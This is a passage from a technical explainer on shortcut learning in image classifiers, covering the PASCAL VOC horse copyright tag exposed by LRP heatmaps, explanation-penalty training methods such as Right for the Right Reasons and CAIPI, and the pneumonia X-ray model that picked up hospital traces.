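| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
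| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the copyright tag. The network led by only about one point on horses, compared with 12 points on average, so a developer who saw only the scores would have thought that the two models recognised horses equally well.

### From a photo to a Fisher vector

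The Fisher vector classifier turns a photo into a long list of numbers in three steps, then applies a simple scoring rule to the list.

The method first shrinks the photo to at most 480 pixels on its longer side, removes the colour, and describes tens of thousands of small overlapping patches. Each description, called a local descriptor, records how strongly the brightness changes in different directions within the patch, so it captures edges and textures. The method then compresses each descriptor from 128 numbers to 80.

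The second step compares these descriptors with a mixture model, which summarises the patches in the training photos as 256 overlapping clusters, each with a centre and a spread. One cluster might contain patches of smooth sky, and another might contain patches with fine vertical stripes. A descriptor can belong partly to several clusters.

The third step pools the descriptors. For each cluster, the Fisher vector records how many of the photo's descriptors belong to it, how far they lie from its centre on average, and whether they are more or less spread out than usual. Pooling loses the positions of the patches, so the method keeps some of that information by making a separate vector for the whole photo, each of three strips and each of the four quarters. It joins the eight vectors into one list of about 330,000 numbers.

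After some rescaling, a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers, using weights learned for "horse", and adds a constant. If the total is positive, the classifier predicts that the photo contains a horse.

This design probably made the tag easy to learn. Printed letters produce sharp edges that look much the same in every tagged photo. The list also has separate numbers for the bottom left quarter, so the classifier could give weight to letter-like edges there without responding to similar edges elsewhere.

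### How LRP divides a score

The heatmaps came from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues published in July 2015 in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Unlike LIME, LRP needs access to the classifier's internal calculations.

It divides the classifier's score for a class, f(x), among the units of each layer in turn, from the last layer down to the pixels. These shares are called relevance. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every layer, so that for the pixels p

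Σ R(p) = f(x)

Because the shares add up, summing them over a region, such as the corner with the tag, gives that region's contribution to the score.

The conservation rule doesn't determine how to divide a unit's relevance. Suppose a unit has relevance R and adds up contributions z₁, z₂ and so on from the units below it. Each contribution is the lower unit's output multiplied by the weight of the connection. The simplest rule divides R in proportion to the contributions:

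Rᵢ = R · zᵢ / Σz

If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1, the first input receives three quarters of the relevance, or 6, and the second receives 2. A lower unit that feeds several upper units adds up the relevance it receives from each.

Contributions can also be negative. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2 and the relevance to be divided between them is 1, they receive 3 and −2, which still add up to 1. The second input's relevance is negative because it lowered the score.

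Bach and colleagues warned that conservation alone doesn't make an explanation meaningful. Dividing the same relevance of 1 by the absolute size of the contributions would give 0.6 and 0.4. These shares also add up to 1, but the second should be negative because that input counted against the class. Bach and colleagues therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, and the choice of rule affects the heatmap.

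The proportional rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3 and −2.9 and the relevance is 1, the inputs receive 30 and −29. Two inputs with almost no combined effect would then dominate the heatmap. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ = R · zᵢ / (Σz + ε · sign(Σz))

With ε at 1, those two inputs receive about 2.7 and −2.6. The ε term adds stability but breaks conservation. For contributions of 3 and −2 and a relevance of 1, the denominator rises from 1 to 2, so the inputs receive 1.5 and −1. These add up to only 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost, and a larger ε removes more.

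The alpha-beta rule avoids this loss by dividing relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

Rᵢ = R · (α · zᵢ⁺ / Σz⁺ + β · zᵢ⁻ / Σz⁻), where α + β = 1

Here zᵢ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and zᵢ⁻ is the same for negative contributions. For the neural network, the researchers set α to 2 and β to −1. With a relevance of 1 to distribute, inputs with contributions of 3 and −2 then receive 2 and −1, which add up to 1. However, this rule fixes the balance between positive and negative relevance in advance, so inputs with contributions of 3 and −0.1 would also receive 2 and −1, even though the second input hardly mattered.

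Under either rule, the constants a network adds at each unit can also absorb some relevance. Users can combine the rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a later paper on tissue images, applies the epsilon rule to a network's final layer and the alpha-beta rule to the layers below it.

### Extending LRP to Fisher vectors

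LRP already had a version for classifiers that pool local descriptors, but it assumed that most contributions were positive. Many numbers in a Fisher vector measure deviations from a cluster's centre, and deviations in opposite directions cancel. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore adapted the method, which still worked backwards from the score.

The linear classifier's score is a sum, so the relevance of each number in the Fisher vector is its value times its weight, plus an equal share of the constant. Each number in the vector is itself a sum over the photo's local descriptors, and the epsilon rule divides the number's relevance among them. Finally, LRP spreads each descriptor's relevance evenly over the pixels of its patch, which makes the Fisher vector heatmaps blurrier than the network's.

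According to an appendix to the preprint of *Analyzing Classifiers*, the epsilon rule gave the best Fisher vector heatmaps of the variants tried, even though it violates conservation. The pixel scores in the horse heatmap therefore may not add up to the classifier's score. They indicate which regions mattered more, but not the exact percentage each contributed.

To check that the heatmaps were informative, Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced a photo's local descriptors with random ones drawn from the mixture model. The classifier's score fell faster when they started with the most relevant descriptors than when they chose the order at random. This is a weak test, since any method with some information about the classifier should beat a random order. Researchers also still dispute how faithfully LRP describes a model, so the claim that the classifier relied on the copyright tag needed evidence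 from outside LRP.

### Removing the tag and adding it

In 2016, the researchers showed that removing the tag from one horse photo completely changed the Fisher vector heatmap but had little effect on the network's. Lapuschkin and colleagues returned to the case in 2019 and reported that about 20% of the benchmark's horse photos had a similar tag at the bottom or bottom left. The tagged photos came from one online archive of horse pictures.

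They also tested the Fisher vector classifier on two pairs of pictures that differed only in the tag:

| Picture | Without the tag | With the tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horse photo from the benchmark | No horse detected | Horse detected |
| Sports car on a green meadow | No horse detected | Horse detected |

Removing the tag from another horse photo also made the classifier miss the horse. The strong relevance in the corner of the classifier's heatmap disappeared, while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The neural network still recognised the horse, and its heatmap hardly changed.

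These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they test the classifier's response directly. The heatmap depends on the researchers' choice of LRP rule and on the value of ε, which don't affect the classifier's output for an edited photo.

Removing the tag showed that the horse and its surroundings were not enough for the classifier to label that photo "horse". Adding the tag to a picture of a car showed that the tag could produce this label without a horse. Retouching the corner might have left traces that lowered the score, which could also explain the first result, but not why the classifier labeled the car "horse" once the tag was added.

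The published edits are individual examples, and neither paper gives a success rate for all the tagged photos. The researchers also placed the car on a meadow, a common background for horses, so the picture may already have been close to the threshold for being classified as a horse. Adding the tag to a street scene would have shown how strong its effect was, and putting other text in the same corner would have shown whether the classifier responded to this particular tag or to any small print.

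A comparison across the whole test set partly supports the claim that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. The classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones. The network's results were about the same with and without the tag, which makes it less likely that the tagged photos, which came from one archive, were easier for other reasons, such as better lighting.

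The same comparison was misleading for hurdles. Both models found more of the horses in photos with hurdles, but the heatmaps suggested that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles as evidence. For the network, they showed relevance on the horses and the riders' knees. Photographers often took the hurdle pictures from the front as the horse jumped, and the network apparently recognised horses well in that pose.

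### How much the tag explains

The tag cannot account for most of the 80.45% average precision, because four fifths of the horse photos lacked it. A classifier that ranked the tagged photos first and the rest at random would score well under 50%. The word "Posting" was also too rare to explain the newsgroup classifier's accuracy.

The Fisher vector classifier must therefore have used other evidence too. Many of the remaining horse photos came from riding competitions, and the classifier responded to the hurdles in them. When the researchers later clustered the heatmaps, they found two groups centred on the tag, one on hurdles, and one on the horse and rider.

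Lapuschkin and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the classifier relied mainly on the tag and was "likely to not detect horses on the real-world data". The edits support the claim about the tag for the tagged photos they tested. The claim about real-world data is too strong without a test on horse photos from another source. A classifier that partly relies on hurdles and riders would probably do worse on horses in a field, but it might still find many of them.

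The tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, which the researchers called "clear evidence that model analysis from observations does not work". Yet the tag is visible in the photos, and the researchers concede in the same appendix that a very attentive person might have spotted it. The delay shows that people who used the benchmark either did not examine the corners of its horse photos or did not think the tags mattered. The researchers looked there because of a heatmap.

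In 2016, Lapuschkin and colleagues recommended using heatmaps while collecting data and choosing models. If a heatmap shows that a classifier relies on an artifact, a developer can choose another model or add photos that break the link between the artifact and the class. For example, the developer could paste the copyright tag into photos of all 20 classes so that it no longer predicts horses.

### Boats and water

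The researchers found a second shortcut in the same classifier, for the class "boat". In almost all the boat photos, most of the relevance lay on the water below the boat. The boats often received negative relevance because they covered part of the water or interrupted the horizon. In one photo, a person who blocked the view of the water also received strongly negative relevance, although almost a third of the benchmark's boat photos include people.

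The network's heatmaps followed the outlines of the boats. In a photo of a shipwreck on land, the network still found evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck, while the Fisher vector classifier found strong evidence against one and labelled the picture "aeroplane". For actual aeroplanes, the Fisher vector classifier relied heavily on clear sky in the upper corners.

Water is a different kind of shortcut from the tag, since boats outside the benchmark are usually on water too. A classifier that relies on water could work well for sorting holiday photos but fail in a shipyard or label an empty lake as a boat. The researchers predicted that its performance on boats out of the water would probably "decrease drastically". This is plausible, but the shipwreck is the only such example they describe.

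### The outside-inside relevance ratio

The researchers also wanted a number for how much a classifier relied on the background. PASCAL VOC includes bounding boxes, which are rectangles that people drew around the objects. For each photo, the researchers divided the average relevance outside the boxes by the average relevance inside them:

μ = (Σ R(q) / |P_out|) / (Σ R(p) / |P_in|)

The first sum is over P_out, the set of pixels q with positive relevance outside the boxes for the class, and the second is over P_in, the set of pixels p with positive relevance inside them. |P_out| and |P_in| are the numbers of pixels in the two sets. The researchers then averaged μ over all photos of a class.

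For example, suppose that 20,000 pixels inside the box have a total positive relevance of 2, and 80,000 pixels outside it have a total of 4. The averages are 0.0001 inside and 0.00005 outside, so μ is 0.5. Two thirds of the positive relevance is still outside the box, so a μ below 1 does not mean that the classifier relied mostly on the object.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
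| --- | --- | --- |
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The Fisher vector classifier's ratio for boats is by far the highest in either column, which agrees with the heatmaps. Its ratio for horses is slightly below its average across all classes, so a developer who used μ to decide which classes to inspect would probably have skipped horses. The tag covers few pixels and appears in only a fifth of the horse photos, so it has little effect on the average. The network's ratio for aeroplanes is the lowest of all, yet clustering later showed that it partly relied on image padding for that class. The ratio helps find broad reliance on scenery, but it can easily miss a small artifact.

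A low ratio doesn't guarantee that a classifier relies on good evidence either. The Fisher vector classifier had a low ratio for sheep because it responded to the wool's texture, which lies inside the box. It largely ignored the animal's shape, and its average precision for sheep was 24 points below the network's.

The two columns are also difficult to compare because the researchers used different LRP rules for the two models. The Fisher vector version spreads relevance evenly over whole patches, so some relevance from the edge of an object falls outside the box. This could raise the ratio even if the classifier relied only on the object. The boxes are also imprecise. For example, the box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle contains a lot of sky.

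The neural network relied less on context overall, but it did not ignore it. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the network based its decisions on the object and ignored the context, yet in their own figures it had the higher ratio in eight of the 20 classes, including chairs, sofas and dining tables. They attributed the high ratios for furniture to cluttered rooms, where these objects often appear together and the models have trouble separating them.

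### Why the two models differed

In 2016, the researchers attributed the difference mainly to the models' design. They thought the Fisher vector classifier made up for its lack of depth by using context, whereas the network could combine simple features into the shape of an object. By 2019, they placed more emphasis on the training data. They also pointed to the use of separate Fisher vectors for parts of the photo, which encourages a classifier to rely on whatever usually appears in a particular place.

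The two classifiers had very different training data. The Fisher vector classifier learned only from the training part of PASCAL VOC 2007, which is small and lacks variety. The network first learned from the much larger ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include zebras and sorrel horses, so it had features that helped it recognise horse-like animals before it received any photos from the benchmark. The researchers then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on about 11,500 photos from PASCAL VOC 2012.

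The network may also have had little opportunity to learn the tag. The researchers reported how common the tag was in the 2007 photos, but not in the 2012 photos. If few of the 2012 horse photos had the tag, training would not have led the network to associate it with horses, and its correct answers after the tag's removal would be little evidence that it could resist such a shortcut.

Image size could also have contributed. The researchers shrank photos to 256 pixels on the longer side for the network, compared with up to 480 for the Fisher vector classifier. They then gave the network only the central 227 by 227 pixels of each test image. Shrinking the photos would have made the letters less distinct, and cropping them might have cut off part of a tag near the edge.

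There is some evidence that a network's architecture affects how much it relies on context. The researchers compared three networks trained on ImageNet and found that GoogLeNet, the deepest and most accurate, relied less on context than the older CaffeNet. But the networks also used different types of layers, and the researchers left the effect of this difference to further study.

A fairer comparison would train both kinds of model on the same photos at the same resolution, with the tag in a fifth of the horse pictures. Pasting the tag into photos of cars would then show whether the network had learned the shortcut too. It might well have, since it had already learned to use the padding in its training pictures.

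## Training models to be right for the right reasons

Crowd workers repaired the newsgroup classifier by marking unsuitable words, which the researchers then deleted from the training data. Photo classifiers are harder to repair this way because the bottom left corner may contain a copyright tag in one picture and a hoof in the next. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, changed the training objective instead of the data. A person marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and training penalises the network for responding to them.

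Constraining a network's explanations during training requires explaining every training example, and recomputing those explanations each time the network's weights change. LIME needs thousands of queries for a single explanation, so Ross and colleagues used input gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input value.

### Input gradients as explanations

Suppose a classifier has two input features, x₁ and x₂, and calculates the probability of a class as

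p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)))

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is a constant. The gradient of p for feature 2 is w₂ · p · (1 − p). If w₂ is 2 and p is 0.5, the gradient is 0.5, so raising x₂ by 0.1 would raise p by about 0.05. At p = 0.9 the gradient is only 0.18, although the weight is the same. Ross and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. When a model is confident, its input gradients can be close to zero even for features that mattered to the prediction.

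The main advantage of gradients over LIME is speed. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain one prediction about a small picture of a digit, while the gradient took 0.000045 seconds. At those speeds, one pass over 60,000 training pictures would take about 26 hours with LIME and less than three seconds with gradients. On the newsgroup messages, gradients picked out the same words as LIME, with similar weights, but also many others.

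### The loss function

Training adjusts a network's weights to minimise a quantity called the loss. For one training example, Ross and colleagues' loss is

−Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + λ₁ Σᵢ (Aᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

For a whole dataset, the first two terms are sums over all the examples.

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which penalises wrong answers. Since yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the term is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.105 for a probability of 0.9.

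The second term, which is new, penalizes only the gradients of input values that a person has marked as irrelevant. The mask A contains a 1 for each of these values and a 0 for all the others, and λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty. An example without annotations has a mask of zeros, so it adds nothing to this term.

The last term is weight decay, a standard penalty on the squares of the network's weights θⱼ.

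In the two-feature example, the probabilities are p and 1 − p. The gradient of log p for feature 2 is w₂(1 − p), and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −w₂p. They add up to

w₂(1 − 2p)

With w₂ = 2 and p = 0.9, the gradient is −1.6 and its square is 2.56. If w₂ falls to 1 while feature 1 keeps p at 0.9, the squared gradient falls to 0.64. The penalty is zero when w₂ is zero. Training therefore pushes w₂ towards zero, and the classifier has to use feature 1 to keep the cross-entropy low.

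At p = 0.5 the penalty is zero whatever the weight, so an example on which the classifier is undecided does not discourage the shortcut. Penalising the gradient of p itself would instead make the penalty shrink as the classifier became more confident. At p = 0.9 the squared gradient is already only 0.03. Ross and colleagues chose log probabilities because they worked best in practice.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) considered rewarding large gradients for relevant features. They decided against it because those gradients should be small when a model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be when it is not.

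### Tests with planted shortcuts

Ross and colleagues made Decoy MNIST by adding a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training pictures, the shade of grey encoded the digit (180 for a 3, 155 for a 4), and in the test pictures it was random. Their small network scored 96% on the ordinary MNIST test. On Decoy MNIST, it scored 99.6% on the training pictures but only 55% on the test pictures. When they masked the squares and applied the penalty, test accuracy rose to 96%.

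For a second dataset, Iris-Cancer, Ross and colleagues joined 100 records of breast tumours to 100 records of iris flowers, so that each diagnosis always came with the same species. The network was right 92% of the time on average, but only 81% when they removed the four flower measurements from the test records. When they penalised the network for relying on those measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. LIME didn't reveal the shortcut, because the only important feature it identified was a tumour measurement. Ross and colleagues suggested that LIME works best on inputs with a few meaningful chunks it can hide, which a table of continuous measurements doesn't have.

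A developer who knew about the shortcuts could have deleted the flower columns in one dataset and blanked out the corners in the other. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty because human annotations may be imprecise, and the network can still use a penalised feature if necessary. That is a reasonable argument for messy data, but these two datasets don't test it.

An experiment on a third dataset measured how many annotations the method needs. The pictures were 5 by 5 pixels in four colours, and two rules separated the classes equally well. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row had three different colours, while in the other class neither was true. Without a penalty, the network consistently learned the corner rule. Penalising reliance on the corners made it switch to the top-row rule, although over a wide range of settings it used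 a mixture of both. The switch took about 1,000 annotated pictures, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated pictures.

These numbers are encouraging, but the corners were the same four pixels in every picture, so one mask worked for all of them. Masking fifty photos in which the shortcut changes position would take much more work.

### When nobody has a mask

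For users who don't know what to mark, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called "find another explanation". It trains a network without a mask and computes the input gradients for all the training examples. It then masks every input value whose gradient is at least a certain fraction, often 0.67, of the largest one, and trains a second network with the penalty, so that this network must find other evidence. The procedure adds the input values with the second network's largest gradients to the mask and trains a third, and so on until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then examines the networks and chooses one.

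On the coloured pictures, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy explanations and low accuracy because no other good rule existed. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the baseline accuracy, though by the last repetition the network had begun to use some of the grey squares again. On Iris-Cancer, later networks did worse on the training data but better on the test data without flower measurements. The newsgroup results were less clear. The explanations highlighted mostly sensible words at each step, but test accuracy was unstable.

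The procedure can therefore remove a shortcut that nobody has identified, but someone still has to recognise the better network. Ross and colleagues could do this using test data that lacked the shortcut. Without such data, an expert would have to judge the networks by their explanations, and the first network would often have the highest held-out accuracy.

### What the penalty requires in advance

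The ordinary version of the method requires someone to know what the shortcut is and where it appears in each input. Ross and colleagues noted that this is difficult when individual input values mean little to a person, as with pixels. Words and table columns are easier to mark.

Choosing λ₁ is also a problem. Developers usually try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. If those data contain the same shortcut as the training data, this procedure favours a weak penalty or none.

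Ross and colleagues recommended raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the weighted penalty are about equal. In the two-feature example, where the cross-entropy is 0.105 and the unweighted penalty is 2.56, λ₁ would be about 0.04. In most of their experiments it was 1,000. An error of a factor of ten in λ₁ made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ made the cross-entropy negligible and left the network guessing. The rule doesn't require clean validation data, but a developer still needs clean test data to check that it has worked. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found tuning unreliable when validation data contained few examples without the shortcut.

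### Correcting explanations during training

Ross and colleagues suggested involving people during training. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) developed a way to do this, which they called explanatory interactive learning. Their algorithm, CAIPI, repeatedly picks an informative example and shows a person the model's prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right for the wrong reasons, the person marks the parts that should not have counted.

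CAIPI then turns each correction into new training examples. If someone marks the copyright tag in a horse photo, CAIPI adds copies of the photo with that area replaced by random values or part of another horse photo. The copies keep the label "horse", so the tag predicts the label less reliably. Unlike a gradient penalty, this works with any classifier, including a random forest.

In 2020, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues compared the two kinds of correction in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, using pictures of clothing with grey squares like those in Decoy MNIST. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each training picture, and 85% with either three copies or the gradient penalty. A simulated user who never made a mistake supplied the corrections, so these figures are probably close to the best that real users could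 achieve.

The researchers also returned to the tagged horse photos, training a network on five classes from PASCAL VOC 2007. Its heatmaps highlighted the tag, so neural networks can learn this shortcut too, which the 2016 comparison had left open. When they trained with the gradient penalty, the heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Accuracy may have fallen only because the network stopped using the tag, which also appeared in some test photos, or the penalty may have made the network worse at recognising animals. Separate scores for photos without the tag would help to tell which.

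### Sugar beet leaves

Schramowski and colleagues mainly studied a shortcut in data they had collected themselves. They photographed discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. About half of the infected discs had visible spots. One network received ordinary colour images, and another received hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light, including infrared. The second network scored 99%, which was suspiciously high for such a hard task.

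Heatmaps showed that for infected leaves the network relied on the agar, the nutrient gel beneath the disc. Measurements confirmed that the gel reflected light differently under infected leaves. A plant physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a classification, and the researchers retrained the network with masks that separated leaf from background. They applied the penalty at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. They had made their heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which highlights areas where that layer's features raise the score for a class.

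They had no images without the shortcut, so they replaced the background in the test images with average values:

| Test images | Original network | Corrected network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As collected | 99% | 95% |
| Background filled with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background filled with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The original network scored 50% with one filling, which is no better than guessing, but 81% with the other. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on how the researchers hid the background, just as LIME's results can depend on the fill colour. The corrected network also lost accuracy when the background changed, perhaps because it still used the gel to some extent or because the artificial backgrounds interfered with classification. But it did better than the original network with both fillings, which is good evidence that the penalty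 reduced its reliance on the gel.

The penalty worked less well with the colour images. Accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but the network kept using the background whatever settings the researchers tried. They attributed this to the missing infrared bands, which had helped the hyperspectral network recognise infected tissue. For a penalty to work, the data must contain enough other evidence for the task.

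The same paper includes a study of trust in which 106 people watched a simulated model learn a simple rule about small black-and-white pictures. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people also saw explanations that came to match the correct rule, and others saw explanations that came to match a wrong one. The wrong explanations lowered trust even when the predictions had become perfect. This design improves on the husky classifier study, which had no sound model for comparison.

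### Shortcuts that a mask cannot isolate

A mask marks where the wrong evidence is, so it can't separate two kinds of evidence in the same place. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with coloured digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training pictures, and the colours were inverted in the test pictures. An ordinary network was right 0.2% of the time, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it relied on the colours. Training with the gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%.

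Rieger and colleagues instead used contextual decomposition, which splits a network's score into the contribution of a chosen group of inputs and the contribution of everything else. They penalised the contribution of single pixels, which have a colour but no shape, and left groups of pixels free to contribute. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, which is still poor for such simple digits, but none of the other penalties they tried did better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut has its own place in the picture, the gradient penalty reached 99.0% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for theirs.

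They also tested a real shortcut in ISIC, a collection of skin images for cancer detection. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers found most of these patches automatically by their colour, so nobody had to mark them by hand. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen benign one, for test images without patches:

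| Training | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| No penalty | 0.87 |
| No penalty, patch images left out | 0.88 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 |

The best penalty improved the result by only 0.02, and leaving out the patch images achieved half of that. The gradient penalty may have scored low partly because of how the researchers trained that network. Penalising gradients requires calculating gradients of gradients, which more than doubles the memory needed, so they had to use small batches and a low learning rate, and could not try many settings.

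### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent comparison, *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025), reports better results for the gradient penalty but also suggests why it can fail. The penalty controls gradients only at the training examples, so the network's output can still change sharply between them. On Decoy MNIST, for instance, a network's response to the grey squares could be flat around shades 180 and 155 but change steeply in between. Its gradients at the training shades would be zero, so the penalty would be zero too, yet the network could still identify the digit from the square.

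Their version therefore varies the masked part of each training example and penalises the steepest gradient it can find. They tested it on six datasets. For five of them, they report accuracy on the group of test examples where each model did worst:

| Dataset and shortcut | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Steepest nearby gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoy MNIST, grey squares | 22.4% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
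| Skin images, added coloured patches | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.5% |
| Film reviews, added names | 0.1% | 64.7% | 83.0% |
| ISIC skin images, real patches | 51.7% | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| Plant images, background | 52.5% | 64.8% | 79.2% |

The original penalty improved the worst group's accuracy every time. The gains were largest for two of the planted shortcuts and only 11 to 12 points for the two real ones. For the plant images, results with the penalty varied so much between training runs (a standard deviation of 20.6 points) that a gain of 12 points is weak evidence of improvement. On the ISIC images, the penalty also lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%, which fits Rieger and colleagues' finding that it damaged the network's overall performance there.

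Some of the improvement may also come from weight decay. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) had already argued that explanation penalties work only with strong smoothing of the model, which lowers performance. When Ghitu and colleagues varied weight decay and the share of training pictures with masks on Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of the older methods changed quickly with weight decay but hardly at all with the share of masks. In the table above, the "no penalty" networks also had no weight decay, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. But Ross and colleagues used the same weight decay throughout their 2017 experiments, so the recovery on Decoy MNIST must have depended on the explanation penalty, even if weight decay helped.

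Ghitu and colleagues' methods worked with masks for only 20% of the training examples, but badly drawn masks did harm. Masks that were too large did the most damage because they also covered evidence the network needed, while masks that were too small had little effect. The researchers therefore recommend a few careful masks over many rough ones. They also warn that a network that loses one shortcut may rely more on another that nobody has masked.

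Several recent methods try to reduce annotation work or extend the approach to new models. *ALIGN*, the method in *From Attribution to Action* (2025), learns its own masks during training, and these worked better than masks from existing image tools. But a mask learned from the same data might include the shortcut. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) uses regions that people expect to matter, such as the box around an object, and applies the idea to image classifiers and to an agent that operates computer screens. More human guidance doesn't always help. In *Divisive Decisions* (2025), using human annotations to control the difference between two classes' heatmaps improved only one of the generalisation tasks, the detection of synthetic faces.

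Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combined explanation guidance with adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes designed to mislead it. They tested the networks on photos from collections they had not used in training. Their method was the most accurate of six in four of the twelve combinations of training and test collections, and never ranked below third. Guidance from human-labelled regions raised accuracy on one unfamiliar collection from 46.6% to 56.8%, so the quality of the guidance mattered here too.

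The network's resistance to misleading changes came mostly from the adversarial training. On animal photos from one camera location, accuracy under attack was 42.4% with explanation guidance and 42.8% without it. The guidance did improve the heatmaps, since removing the areas they highlighted reduced the network's confidence by 58 percentage points, compared with 38 without guidance.

A better-looking heatmap is weaker evidence. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour in scans. They used a penalty that encourages heatmaps to stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped, without telling the network where the tumours are. The strongest point of the heatmap then fell on the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%. But of three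 tests of whether the highlighted areas affected the network's output, one improved, one got worse and one did not change.

The experiment used only one dataset and one random seed, and its penalty differs from Ross and colleagues'. Still, its result is a good reason to be cautious about the corrected horse network, whose heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag. The sugar beet experiment is better evidence of a repair because the researchers changed the background and measured how often the network was still right.

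## The pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

A chest X-ray contains traces of the hospital that made it, such as the metal token that a technician places on the patient to mark the left or right side. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another, those traces help to predict the diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether neural networks take advantage of this. They used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems:

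| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | X-rays with pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

The researchers gave two reasons for Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too ill to travel to the X-ray department. The software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's radiology reports also counted a case as pneumonia when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

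### Tests inside and outside the training hospitals

Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
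| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The researchers compared each network's performance on new images from its training hospitals with its performance on images from elsewhere. Performance was significantly worse elsewhere in three of the five comparisons. The other two involved Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

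One hospital's images may also be harder to classify than another's, so it is fairer to compare two networks on the same images. On the Mount Sinai images, the Mount Sinai network scored 0.107 higher than the NIH network. On the NIH images, the NIH network scored only 0.033 higher, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Even the larger gap could have causes other than shortcuts, because the hospitals treated different patients and the labels came from different methods.

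The same network scored 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images separately. AUC is based on pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, and pooling adds pairs with one X-ray from each hospital. Given the pneumonia rates, in about 73% of the pooled pairs the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right without using anything in the lungs. It ties on the roughly 25% of pairs from a single hospital, and ties count as half. Its AUC should therefore be about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

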